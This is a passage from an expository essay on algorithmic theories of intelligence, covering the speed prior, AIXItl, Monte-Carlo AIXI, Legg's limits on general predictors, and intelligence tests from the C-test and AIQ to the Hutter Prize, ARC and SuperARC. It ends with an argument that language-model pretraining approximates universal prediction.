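where $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that program $p$ takes to print $x$. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps costs about 30, and so does a 10-bit program that runs for a million steps. $Kt$ is computable because a program that simply copies out $x$ sets an upper limit on the cost, and one only has to check finitely many programs, each for a limited time, to see whether any is cheaper. Some proposed intelligence tests use $Kt$ to grade their questions.

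A search procedure called FAST tries programs in this order. In phase $i$, it runs every program of $\ell\le i$ bits for $2^{i-\ell}$ steps. In phase 30, the 20-bit program gets 1,024 steps and the 10-bit program gets 1,048,576, so both finish. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before.

Jürgen Schmidhuber turned this procedure into a prior. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* postulates that the total probability of everything that takes more than $t$ steps to compute should be inversely proportional to $t$. Each phase does twice the work of the previous one, so it should get half the weight. The result is the speed prior, which *The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) presents as a new measure of simplicity.

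For over a decade nobody knew how well the speed prior predicts, except on data drawn from a similar prior. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved the first general bounds, mainly for a variant that divides each program's usual weight by its running time:

$$S(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}.$$

Suppose a 100-bit program prints the sequence and takes $n^2$ steps to print the first $n$ symbols. Then $S$ gives those symbols a probability of at least $2^{-100}/n^2$. Each error at least halves this probability, so there can be at most $100+2\log_2 n$ errors. For a million symbols that is about 140, compared with 100 for the exact mixture. The bound grows with the logarithm of $n$ whenever the running time is polynomial in $n$. If the program took $2^n$ steps, the bound would grow by one error per symbol and so guarantee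 nothing.

Computable versions still require a lot of computation. Filan and colleagues show that computing their prior takes at most doubly exponential time, and that polynomial time is not enough. Schmidhuber's original version takes at most exponential time in general, and only polynomial time on sequences that are computable in polynomial time. But its weights fall by a factor of four, rather than two, for each extra bit of program length, and Filan and colleagues left open how well it predicts random sources. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) uses a version with fixed-length programs, which a finite computation can evaluate exactly.

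### AIXItl

Hutter gave AIXI a time limit in the paper that introduced it, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The obvious approach is to limit the mixture to hypotheses of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps. The resulting agent does at least as well as any agent that plans by brute force with one such hypothesis. Hutter considered this comparison uninteresting, because a chess program that searches by brute force within a reasonable time plays very badly.

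His agent AIXI*tl* therefore chooses among complete policies, which may use any clever method. Each candidate program outputs an action together with a claim about how much reward it expects to collect. A bad program could claim the maximum every time, so AIXI*tl* accepts only programs with a proof that they never claim more than their true expected reward under the universal mixture. It works as follows:

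1. Before acting, go through all strings of $l_P$ bits, treat each as a possible proof, and keep the programs for which one of these strings proves that the program never overstates its value.
2. Discard programs longer than $l$ bits.
3. At each step, run every remaining program on the history for at most $t$ steps. If a program does not finish, set its claim to 0.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest claim, observe the result and go back to step 3.

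The agent's claims are always at least as high as those of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. The time this takes is of the order of

$$l_P^2\cdot2^{l_P}\ \text{once, at the start,}\qquad 2^l\cdot t\ \text{for every action.}$$

Suppose $l$ is only 100 bits, which is less than this sentence takes up as plain text. There are about $10^{30}$ programs of that length. A computer finishing a billion billion of them per second would need about 40,000 years to choose one action. At 1,000 bits there are about $10^{301}$ programs. The search for proofs takes even longer, because a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program.

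Faster computers hardly change this. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which includes gains from better algorithms, grows about tenfold per year. That would add 3.3 bits to $l$ each year, so going from 100 bits to 1,000 would take about 270 years. Energy also limits $l$. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules. If $l$ were 200 and each program erased a single bit, one action would use as much energy as the Sun gives off in almost 400,000 years.

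Some limitations are unrelated to speed. AIXI*tl* does not use a program that acts well but cannot justify its actions with a high claim, or whose reliability has no short proof. It may also switch programs mid-plan, and the new program must continue a strategy it did not start, which is difficult in chess. Hutter later found a way to remove the factor $2^l$, but only by adding an even larger fixed computation time at the start.

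### An approximation that ran

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) gave up universality to get an agent that runs on an ordinary workstation. They replaced AIXI's mixture of all programs with a mixture of context trees, and its exhaustive planning with random sampling.

A context tree predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. The simplest tree uses only the overall counts of 0s and 1s. A tree that uses the last bit has separate counts for what follows a 0 and what follows a 1. Deeper trees distinguish more situations but have less data about each. The agent averages over all trees up to a maximum depth and gives larger trees less weight, much as AIXI gives less weight to longer programs. There are 458,330 trees of depth five or less, and the experiments used depths of 32 to 96 bits.

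Averaging over so many trees is possible because they share their parts. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) gives the rule for the probability $P_n$ that a node $n$ assigns to the data that reached it:

$$P_n=\tfrac12P_n^{\text{counts}}+\tfrac12P_{n0}P_{n1}.$$

The first term is the prediction from the node's counts if the branch ends there. The second splits the data by one more bit of the past. Nodes at the maximum depth have only the first term, and working upwards from them gives the average over all trees. Each new bit changes only the nodes on a single branch, so the time per step does not grow with the length of the history.

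To plan, the agent uses the trees to simulate hundreds or thousands of possible futures. It favors actions that have brought high simulated rewards, but also tries some it has rarely tried. During each simulation it updates the trees as if the simulated events were real, then reverses the updates. Like AIXI, it can therefore value an action for the information it would bring, but only if that information leads to higher reward within the few steps it looks ahead. Veness and colleagues had to add random exploration to make up for this short horizon.

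They tested the agent on nine small games. In Tiger, for example, gold lies behind one of two doors and a tiger behind the other. Opening the door with the gold earns 10, and opening the other costs 100. Listening costs 1 and reveals the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. The agent starts without knowing the rules of any game. On eight of the games it came close to the best possible score:

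| Game | Steps of experience | Search time per action | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
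| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

Each game has its own reward scale, so scores can be compared only within a game. In Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, the best possible average against this opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056. The agent did at least as well as two other learning algorithms wherever Veness and colleagues compared them.

Most of the performance came from the learned model. When Veness and colleagues replaced the search tree with a simpler sampler, the scores hardly changed except in rock-paper-scissors, where the average fell to 0.20, and Extended Tiger, where it fell to −0.97. In Extended Tiger the player must listen while seated and then stand up before opening a door, which requires planning several steps ahead.

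The ninth game was a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ possible states, in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and flee from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound, because a tree that looks back a limited number of bits would need far too much data.

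Neural networks soon made more progress with images. Leike describes DeepMind's deep Q-network, published in 2013 and 2015, which learned to play Atari games from screen pixels and reached 75% of a human tester's performance on 29 of 49 games. It uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action, without keeping a mixture of hypotheses. Researchers have also trained networks to approximate the universal mixture itself.

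### Why a general predictor cannot be simple

Solomonoff's predictor takes one line to define. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that no computable predictor is almost as short and almost as general, even with unlimited data and computing time.

Legg counts a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making errors on it. As in Putnam's argument, a program can run any computable predictor and print the opposite of each prediction. This program is a fixed number of bits, $c$, longer than the predictor, so a 500-bit predictor fails on some sequence that a program of at most $500+c$ bits can generate. A predictor that learns every sequence generated by programs of up to $n$ bits must therefore be at least about $n$ bits long itself.

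Predictors of almost that length exist. One contains the number of programs of up to $n$ bits that print forever. At each step it runs all programs of up to $n$ bits until that many have printed enough symbols, and then predicts with one that agrees with the data. Eventually only the programs that print forever are left, and the predictor stops making errors. The stored number takes a little over $n$ bits, and no program can compute it for every $n$.

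Despite the theorem, a simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a short predictor can learn any sequence that repeats a block, even a block of a million random bits. Legg also shows that one fixed, short predictor can learn every sequence whose program prints the first $n$ symbols in fewer than $2^n$ steps once $n$ is large enough. The sequences that require complex predictors are therefore so slow to compute that nobody could produce more than their first symbols. This makes the theorem much less discouraging in practice, although Legg's short predictor is also too slow to use, because it runs all programs of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each.

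Legg's second theorem applies to any formal system of mathematics that proves no falsehoods. Once $n$ is large enough, the system cannot prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to $n$ bits, even though infinitely many predictors do. The reasoning is the same as for the twelve-word phrase. If such proofs existed, a short program could search for the first one and print the predictor it describes. The program would need only about $\log_2 n$ bits plus a constant, but that predictor would have a complexity of at least about $n$ bits.

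Legg estimates that this limit begins at around $n = 1{,}000$ for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine. He concludes that developing very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental. The theorem rules out only guarantees that cover all sequences up to a given complexity, so one can still prove that a predictor works on a narrower class of sequences, as Filan and colleagues did for sources that are quick to compute.

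### Should the definition count the cost?

The computer scientist Pei Wang thinks a theory of intelligence should assume limited resources from the start. Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to one's environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. On this view AIXI, which has unlimited computing power, does not face the problem that intelligence exists to solve. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a formal measure that keeps a weighted average over goals and environments but divides performance by the computing effort used.

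Legg and Hutter replied that adding a limit on resources to the definition would be either superfluous or wrong. If limited resources are an unavoidable part of reality, every real agent has to cope with them, so the definition need not mention them. If they are avoidable, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They added that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller.

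The second half of this reply is convincing, but the first does not quite fit their formula. In their framework, the environment waits as long as the agent needs to choose its next action, so an agent that takes a second per move and one that takes a million years get the same score if they make the same moves. Limited resources therefore affect the score only if the environments include a clock.

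Goertzel's ratio has the opposite problem. Suppose one agent scores 0.8 with 1,000 units of computation, and another scores 0.01 with a thousandth of a unit. The second agent has a ratio more than 10,000 times as high, although it can do almost nothing.

Ignoring limits on computation separates the difficulty of learning from the difficulty of computing, which are easy to confuse. With unlimited computing power, one could solve chess by examining every possible game, but as Leike and Hutter point out, that power alone would not be enough to drive a car or look after a nephew. Those tasks also require learning from experience, and AIXI is a proposal for how to do that. Hutter's example of the reverse case is a message encrypted with a public key. AIXI has little to learn to read it, because a short program can factor the key and decode the message. The only difficulty is how long the program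 takes to run. Solomonoff defended the uncomputable predictor similarly, and Neth quotes him calling it "a kind of 'gold standard'" for induction.

Sunehag (2026) of Google DeepMind, in *From Grind to Grasp*, accounts for the work a system does without reducing it to a single ratio. The paper defines a system's grasp of a task as the performance it can reach at each possible budget of work, with a fixed allowance of extra information. One system has better grasp than another if it can match every level of performance the other reaches, using no more work than the other needs. In the example above, the agent that uses less work would not beat the other, because no budget lets it reach 0.8. But some pairs of systems cannot be ranked, for instance if one chess engine plays better with little computation and the other with a lot.

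How much information a system is allowed matters because computation done in advance can replace computation done later. A chess engine with a table of solved endgames needs less calculation during play, but somebody had to compute the table. Anyone comparing systems therefore has to specify whether such a table is part of the system and whether the computation used to build it counts.

Sunehag calls success through sheer effort "grind". One of his examples is OpenAI's September 2026 proof that a form of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. About 10,000 AI agents produced the proof in 88 hours and generated some 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A system that found the proof in a single page of working would get the same credit under the Legg-Hutter score, but Sunehag's measure would distinguish the two. Whether the proof gives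 mathematicians methods that reduce their own work on related problems is a separate question under his measure.

The unit used to measure computing resources also matters. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold per year, so a task that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years. If Goertzel's measure counted resources in dollars, an unchanged program would become about 4,000 times as intelligent over that period. Counting computational steps avoids this, but the number of steps depends on the machine that runs the program.

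## Can the definition be turned into a test?

Nobody can compute the Legg-Hutter score exactly, but a test needs only an estimate. The tester has to pick a finite number of tasks, limit the time for each, and replace $K$ with something computable. Researchers started building such tests in the late 1990s, before Legg and Hutter published their formula.

### Letter sequences

The C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo developed with colleagues, looks like part of an ordinary IQ test. The subject sees some letters and has to name the next one. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *C-tests revisited*, gives three items with their complexities:

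| Complexity | Sequence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | d |

The first sequence moves three letters forward each time. The second alternates between a, z, y, x and a, c, e, g. The third can be read in blocks, *cab*, *dbcc*, *ecddd*, in which the first two letters each move forward by one and the last letter is repeated one more time. The complexities are values of $Kt$, the measure that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length.

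Any continuation of a sequence fits some rule, so the designers kept only sequences whose simplest rule had no alternative of similar complexity. This reduces how much the answers depend on the reference machine but doesn't eliminate the dependence.

People solved fewer items as the complexity rose, which is good evidence that a complexity measure computed without data about people can predict what people find difficult. Those who did well also tended to do well on a conventional IQ test.

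It is much weaker evidence that the test measures intelligence in machines, because people who are good at sequences tend to have many other skills, while a program written for sequences has no others. A 2017 review of Hernández-Orallo's book *The Measure of All Minds* on the blog Bayesian Investor points to a 960-line program that performs at human level on this kind of test without being a breakthrough in AI. According to *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012), the program was based on the idea that most IQ questions come in a small number of formats.

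The C-test also leaves out exploration and planning, because the subject's answers don't affect what comes next.

### A test that can stop at any time

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) designed an interactive test for any agent, from an ape to a machine far faster than people. The tester can stop it at any moment and still get a score.

"Measuring Universal Intelligence: Towards an Anytime Intelligence Test" restricts which environments its test can draw from the universal prior. Without restrictions, the simplest environments would keep coming up, and many of them reveal nothing about the agent. For example, an environment that always gives the same reward has a short program, but every agent earns the same in it. The test therefore requires every environment to be reward-sensitive, which means that at any point the agent's next few actions can still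 change its total reward. This rules out environments where an agent can get permanently stuck with high or low rewards whatever it does. Each environment must also be balanced, with rewards between −1 and 1 and an average of 0 for an agent that acts at random.

In one of their examples, a robot has three buttons, each belonging to a cell. One cell holds a white ball, another holds a black ball, and the third is empty. The reward is 1 for pressing the white ball's button, −1 for the black ball's, and 0 for the empty cell's. The balls appear in four arrangements with equal probability, and the black ball is never in the first cell. A robot that always presses the first button averages ½, one that always presses the second or always presses the third averages −¼, and one that presses at random averages 0. A robot that looks for the white ball and presses its button gets 1 every time.

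The complexity of an environment is the length of its program plus the logarithm of its slowest response, so a program that keeps the agent waiting counts as more complex. The test then works as follows:

1. Start at complexity 1 with a time slot of one microsecond.
2. Choose an environment of about the current complexity that the agent has not met before, and record the agent's average reward $r$ when the slot ends.
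3. Multiply the complexity by $1+r/2$ and the time slot by 1.5, then go back to step 2.
4. When time runs out, average the rewards from all the environments.

An agent with perfect rewards moves up by half a level's complexity each round, and one that always gets −1 moves down by half. The scoring also guards against an agent that acts at random until its average is positive and then does nothing. If an agent makes its last move a fifth of the way through a slot, only the first fifth of its actions count.

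Starting from a microsecond makes the test fair to very fast machines but puts people at a disadvantage. The slot doesn't exceed a second until after 35 environments, so someone who needs a second per action scores 0 in all of them. A four-minute test has about 46 environments, so this person's average cannot exceed 11/46, or 0.24. After an hour the limit is still about a third, because the slots keep getting longer and few new environments fit in. Speed does matter less in longer tests, as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe want, but its effect fades very slowly. A tester who already knows the agent's speed can start with longer slots.

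### People against a simple learner

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, tried a simplified version, without the time pressure, on 20 staff and doctoral students from a university department. They gave the same test to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation.

The test had seven environments, each a network of three to nine cells. Two figures called Good and Evil moved through the cells in a repeating pattern. Good left rewards and Evil left punishments, but the players had to work out which was which. Human players saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a skull for Evil would have given them an unfair advantage. Each player made 350 moves in all.

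Q-learning averaged 0.259 and people averaged 0.237, a difference that is not statistically significant. Judging by the published test statistic, the sample of 20 people was too small to rule out a true human lead of about 0.05 or a deficit of about 0.09. Both scored lower on more complex patterns, with a correlation between complexity and score of −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had chosen the algorithm's settings by trying 400 combinations on environments of this type, which gave it some advantage.

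Insa-Cabrera and colleagues do not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that something was wrong with the test and suspected the choice of environments. The universal prior favours very simple patterns, and even complex environments drawn from it rarely offer rich interaction. They wanted to give more weight to environments where agents build on earlier knowledge and interact with other agents.

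One could also accept the tie between people and Q-learning as a fact about people, which it would be under Legg and Hutter's definition. They had written in 2007 that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues rejected the result, and so judged the measure against an idea of intelligence they already had. That seems to me a reasonable way to improve a test, but it means they did not rely on the formula alone to decide what the test should measure.

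Hernández-Orallo later traced part of the trouble to how the tasks were graded. In a letter sequence, the rule that produces the sequence is also the solution. In an interactive task the two can come apart, since an enormously complicated environment may reward an agent for always pressing the same button. Hernández-Orallo's alternative is to grade a task $\mu$ by the shortest policy that does acceptably well in it:

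$$h(\mu)=\min\{\ell(\pi) : \text{the expected result of } \pi \text{ in } \mu \text{ is at least } 1-\varepsilon\}.$$

An 80-bit policy then fails every task of difficulty 81 or more, because if it succeeded, the task's difficulty would be at most 80. A tester can therefore add up an agent's success rates at all difficulties and get a finite total, without giving most of the weight to easy tasks. The tester still has to choose which tasks to use at each difficulty, and searching for the shortest acceptable policy soon becomes impractical.

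### Random programs as environments

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, stayed much closer to the original formula. They flip coins to write a program, let the agent interact with it, record the total reward, and repeat this $N$ times. The estimate is the plain average

$$\hat\Upsilon(\pi)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat V^{\pi}_{p_i},$$

where $\hat V^{\pi}_{p_i}$ is the agent's reward from one trial with program $p_i$. The formula needs no weights because a program that is one bit longer already comes up half as often. It also avoids computing any complexities. To grade a 15-symbol program for the C-test, a computer had to run more than 2 trillion programs.

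The programs are written in BF, a minimal language with eight one-character instructions, to which Legg and Veness added a ninth that writes a random symbol. In each cycle, the program reads the agent's actions and has 1,000 computing steps to print an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. About 90% of programs do this, and the test discards the rest. One random bit determines whether the program's rewards change sign, so an agent that acts at random scores 0. Alexander and Hutter later used the same sign change in their theoretical version.

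Legg and Veness call the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They compared six agents, and in trials of 100,000 cycles the scores rose in this order:

1. Random, which ignores everything.
2. Freq, which tracks the average reward of each action but ignores observations.
3. Q(0), a basic form of Q-learning.
4. Q(λ), which also gives credit to actions further back.
5. HLQ(λ), which adjusts its own learning rate.
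6. MC-AIXI, the approximation of AIXI that Veness and colleagues had built from context trees.

Legg and Hutter had argued for this sort of order in 2007, but without a proof. In shorter trials MC-AIXI dropped in the ranking, apparently because its complex model takes longer to learn, while the other five kept their order. The ranking therefore depends on trial length, a choice that the original formula avoids by limiting total reward.

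To check whether the results also depended on the language, Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the tape from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, enlarged the observations, and swapped the order of observation and reward. The results stayed qualitatively the same. However, these are small changes to one language, and they acknowledge that BF is only one data point. They expect a language like Lisp to favour agents that handle lists well, and one like Prolog to favour agents that handle logical rules. The experiment doesn't contradict the reversals that Leike and Hutter later proved possible, because those need a machine built to produce them, but it does suggest that an ordinary small language need not produce absurd rankings.

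The sampled environments were less trivial than Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had feared. Almost 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, but a substantial share had 20 or more, and many with about 30 symbols produced behaviour that Legg and Veness could not understand by inspection.

Rare environments are a harder problem for this method. Legg and Veness used 10,000 programs for most agents. A group of environments with a total weight of one in a million has a 1% chance of appearing even once in such a sample. If the tasks that separate a superintelligence from a capable human are that rare, the two would get the same AIQ.

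### Compressing an encyclopedia

A compression test doesn't require sampling environments. The computer scientist Matt Mahoney argued in 1999 that a machine with a good enough model of text could pass the Turing test. If it can calculate the probability of any conversation, it can calculate how likely each reply is to follow a given question, and answer as a person would. Better prediction allows better compression, so the size of a compressed file measures how good the model is.

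The prize that Hutter founded in 2006 applies this idea to the first gigabyte of Wikipedia. Its website, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, says that intelligence is a slippery concept, but "file sizes are hard numbers." The record is about 110 MB, or 0.88 bits per character, compared with 322 MB for the common compression program gzip. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll hold the record with fx2-cmix, and *The Hutter Prize* (Fraser, 2026) still listed it as the best solution in January 2026. A later submission, *cmix-obias*, builds on the same program.

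The Hutter Prize rules set the award at

$$500{,}000\text{ euros}\times\frac{L-S}{L},$$

where $L$ is the old record and $S$ the new one. An entry has to improve the record by at least 1%, which now means saving about 1.1 MB for 5,000 euros. $S$ includes the programs as well as the compressed file. Without this rule, an entrant could put the whole text into the program and submit an empty file. With it, each record is an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the text, apart from a constant for the machine.

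The same rule excludes large language models. *The Hutter Prize*, a CoRecursive podcast episode, explains that a language model can beat every record and still win nothing because its own size counts. A model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 14 GB, which is 14 times the size of the uncompressed text. By contrast, the small neural network that *cmix-obias* adds as a correction has 23 kilobytes of weights. Entries must also run within about 50 hours on one ordinary processor core with limited memory. Two other programs, neither of which uses a large language model, compress the text to about 107 and 108 MB but do not qualify.

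Counting the model's size is right if the aim is to approximate $K$ for this one file. But it is a poor way to test the strongest AI systems, because a large model can't save enough on a gigabyte of text to offset its own size. If a 14 GB model saved 0.2 bits per character compared with a small program, it would have to compress about 560 GB of text before the savings exceeded its size.

Fraser also suspects that one could tune a compressor to this particular gigabyte, as recent entries probably are, and asks whether a better compressor is more intelligent. Hernández-Orallo likewise rejects compression as a sufficient measure, because some programs compress better than people without being more intelligent. Bayesian Investor finds this argument unconvincing, because people remember the gist rather than trying to store every character, and nobody has a fair way to score that.

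### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill, because a developer can give a system skill at any fixed task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a given range of tasks.

For each task, the formula divides the difficulty of generalising by the sum of the system's prior knowledge and its experience in training. It then averages the results over the tasks, giving more weight to more valuable ones. All three quantities are defined using algorithmic information theory. The difficulty of generalising is the share of the shortest adequate solution that the shortest program for the training examples leaves unspecified. Prior knowledge is the share of the solution that the system contained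 at the start, and experience is the relevant information it gained during training. If two systems learn a task with a difficulty of 0.6, and prior knowledge and experience add up to 0.3 for one and 0.6 for the other, the first scores 2 and the second scores 1.

Chollet objects to universal measures because he thinks no intelligence is universal. Human abilities suit human problems, and the No Free Lunch theorem implies that an advantage on some problems brings a disadvantage on others. He therefore argues that a useful test should keep to human kinds of tasks and assume only the basic knowledge people have from early childhood, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Legg and Hutter had already replied to the theorem by noting that their measure doesn't weight all environments equally, and this reply also applies to Chollet's argument. Their formula rewards fast learning to some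 extent, because an agent that learns slowly misses early rewards. But it counts only rewards, so an agent with the right knowledge built in scores as well as one that learns it instantly.

Chollet's formula is no easier to compute than Legg and Hutter's. The ARC benchmarks, which grew out of his paper, approximate the idea behind the formula by giving unfamiliar puzzles with few examples. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, uses interactive environments without instructions, so the agent has to work out both the goal and how to reach it.

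AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup. With software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, cautions that solving it does not prove general intelligence. The same model can appear much more or less able depending on how the tester connects it to the task, a problem Legg illustrated with the example of Stephen Hawking cut off from his computer. The benchmark also counts actions but cannot measure how much relevant experience a model gained in training, which Chollet's formula requires.

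### SuperARC

Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, in *SuperARC*, published in 2026, returned to sequences and reached a very different verdict on language models. Their tests ask models to predict the next digits of a sequence, and to write formulas or programs that reproduce it. The ranking uses 100 short binary sequences, for each of which the model has to supply a formula. Correct answers fall into three groups. Some merely print the sequence, some list the positions of the ones, and some do neither, which counts as real abstraction. If $\rho_1$, $\rho_2$ and $\rho_3$ are the shares of abstract, positional and printed answers, the score is

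$$\varphi=\delta_1\rho_1+\frac{\delta_2\rho_2}{10}+\frac{\delta_3\rho_3}{100},$$

where each $\delta$ is between 0 and 1 and rises with the degree of compression.

| System | Kind of answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own method (CTM/BDM) | All abstract | 1.000 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | All positional | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% abstract, 14% positional, 80% wrong | 0.033 |
| DeepSeek | All printed | 0.007 |
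| ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 | All wrong | 0.000 |

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that language models are far from general intelligence, that newer versions are often worse than earlier ones, and that further progress requires combining them with symbolic methods.

The scores don't support so strong a conclusion. The method in the first row estimates complexity by running huge numbers of small programs, and the same method grades the answers, so its perfect score holds "by design". The table also lists a perfect score for AIXI, which nobody can run. In addition, printing the string is often the right answer. Most short binary strings have no description shorter than themselves, so a system that prints a random one has usually found its best description, but it still gets almost no credit.

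The scores of 0.000 are also odd, because a model could have avoided one by copying out a tenth of the sequences correctly, which these models can certainly do. They may have attempted ambitious formulas and got them wrong, or misunderstood what the test wanted. Either would be a failure on this task, but wouldn't show that they reason worse than their predecessors. When the researchers included integer sequences, the language models did much better. The researchers attributed this to memorisation and left the integer sequences out of the ranking. Their explanation is plausible, but recognising a familiar pattern is also part of what the C-test measured in people.

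Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues accept that a system could excel at their test and still lack common sense or social intelligence. Their ranking predates GPT-6 Astra.

### Has anyone placed a current system on the scale?

Only small learning programs like those Legg and Veness tested have an estimated Legg-Hutter score of the kind described here. No current language model appears to have one. AGI Society lists many results for GPT-6 Astra in mathematics, programming and computer use, but people chose the tasks in these benchmarks and did not weight them by program length.

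Someone could in principle connect a language model to random BF programs. At Legg and Veness's scale, 10,000 programs with 100,000 cycles each would take a billion decisions, which would cost a million dollars at a tenth of a cent per decision. The tester would have to decide how much of the history the model may see and whether it may write and run its own code. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that such choices could change the score a great deal.

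## Do large language models approximate universal prediction?

Nobody has measured a large language model's Legg-Hutter score, but there is a theoretical argument that training moves such a model towards Solomonoff's predictor. A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to each possible next token. In pretraining, the first stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters (often billions of numbers) to improve these probabilities on a huge collection of text. The argument has five steps:

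1. Pretraining minimises log-loss, which is the same as minimising the length of the compressed data.
2. If the data come from many sources, the predictor with the lowest expected log-loss is a Bayesian mixture of the sources, weighted by how often each occurs in training.
3. If the sources occur with the weights of the universal prior, this mixture is Solomonoff's.
4. Text from the internet is similar enough to data from such a prior.
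5. Real networks come close enough to the lowest possible loss.

The first two steps are theorems, and the third follows from the definition of Solomonoff's mixture. The fourth is an analogy, and the fifth is an assumption about how well training works.

### From log-loss to a mixture

The log-loss on a token is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains step 1 with arithmetic coding, using the word AIXI as an example. The coder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first letters in proportion to their probabilities. If A has probability 0.45, the coder keeps the part from 0 to 0.45. It divides this part in the same way for the second letter, and if I has probability 0.6, it keeps a piece 0.27 wide. The final width is the product of all the probabilities,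 so $-\log_2$ of that width is the total log-loss. Specifying a number inside the final piece takes that many bits, to within a couple of bits.

For step 2, suppose that each training sequence comes from a source $\nu$ picked at random with probability $w_\nu$. The sequences then follow the mixture $\xi=\sum_\nu w_\nu\nu$, and Li and Teng write the expected loss of any predictor $\rho$ as

$$\mathcal L(\rho)=H(\xi)+D(\xi\,\|\,\rho).$$

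The first term is the entropy of the mixture, which does not depend on the predictor. The second is the expected excess code length, which is zero only if $\rho$ gives the same probabilities as $\xi$.

Suppose that half the training sequences come from a fair coin and half from a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. A network achieves the lowest loss by giving heads a probability of 0.70 on the first flip and 0.88 after five heads in a row, as Bayes' rule requires. The network's parameters stay fixed while it reads the flips, so training has to produce a network that can learn from its input, an ability researchers call in-context learning.

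Step 4 is much weaker. The digits of π and of √11 both have short programs, but the web contains far more copies of π, so a model trained on the web will give π more weight. The best predictor of web text is a mixture weighted by what people write about, and these weights need not resemble $2^{-K}$. A network also does limited computation for each token, whereas the universal prior includes programs that run for an extremely long time. In their report for Google DeepMind, Genewein and colleagues suggest only that one can view pretraining as a "resource-bounded approximation of universal compression".

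### Compressing pictures with a language model

Delétang and colleagues tested how general a language model's predictions are. They took 1 GB each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech, and cut the data into pieces of 2,048 bytes. They compressed each piece using the predictions of Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters trained mainly on text. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original. The first four rows are for standard compression programs, which ran on the uncut data.

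| Compressor | Images | Speech | Text | Random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 | 100.0 |
| LZMA2 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 100.0 |
| PNG (for images) | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 | 100.0 |
| FLAC (for audio) | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 | 107.8 |
| Small network trained on Wikipedia | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.0 | 224.0 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 48.0 | 21.0 | 8.3 | 100.8 |
| Chinchilla 70B, counting its parameters | 14,048 | 14,021 | 14,008 | 14,101 |

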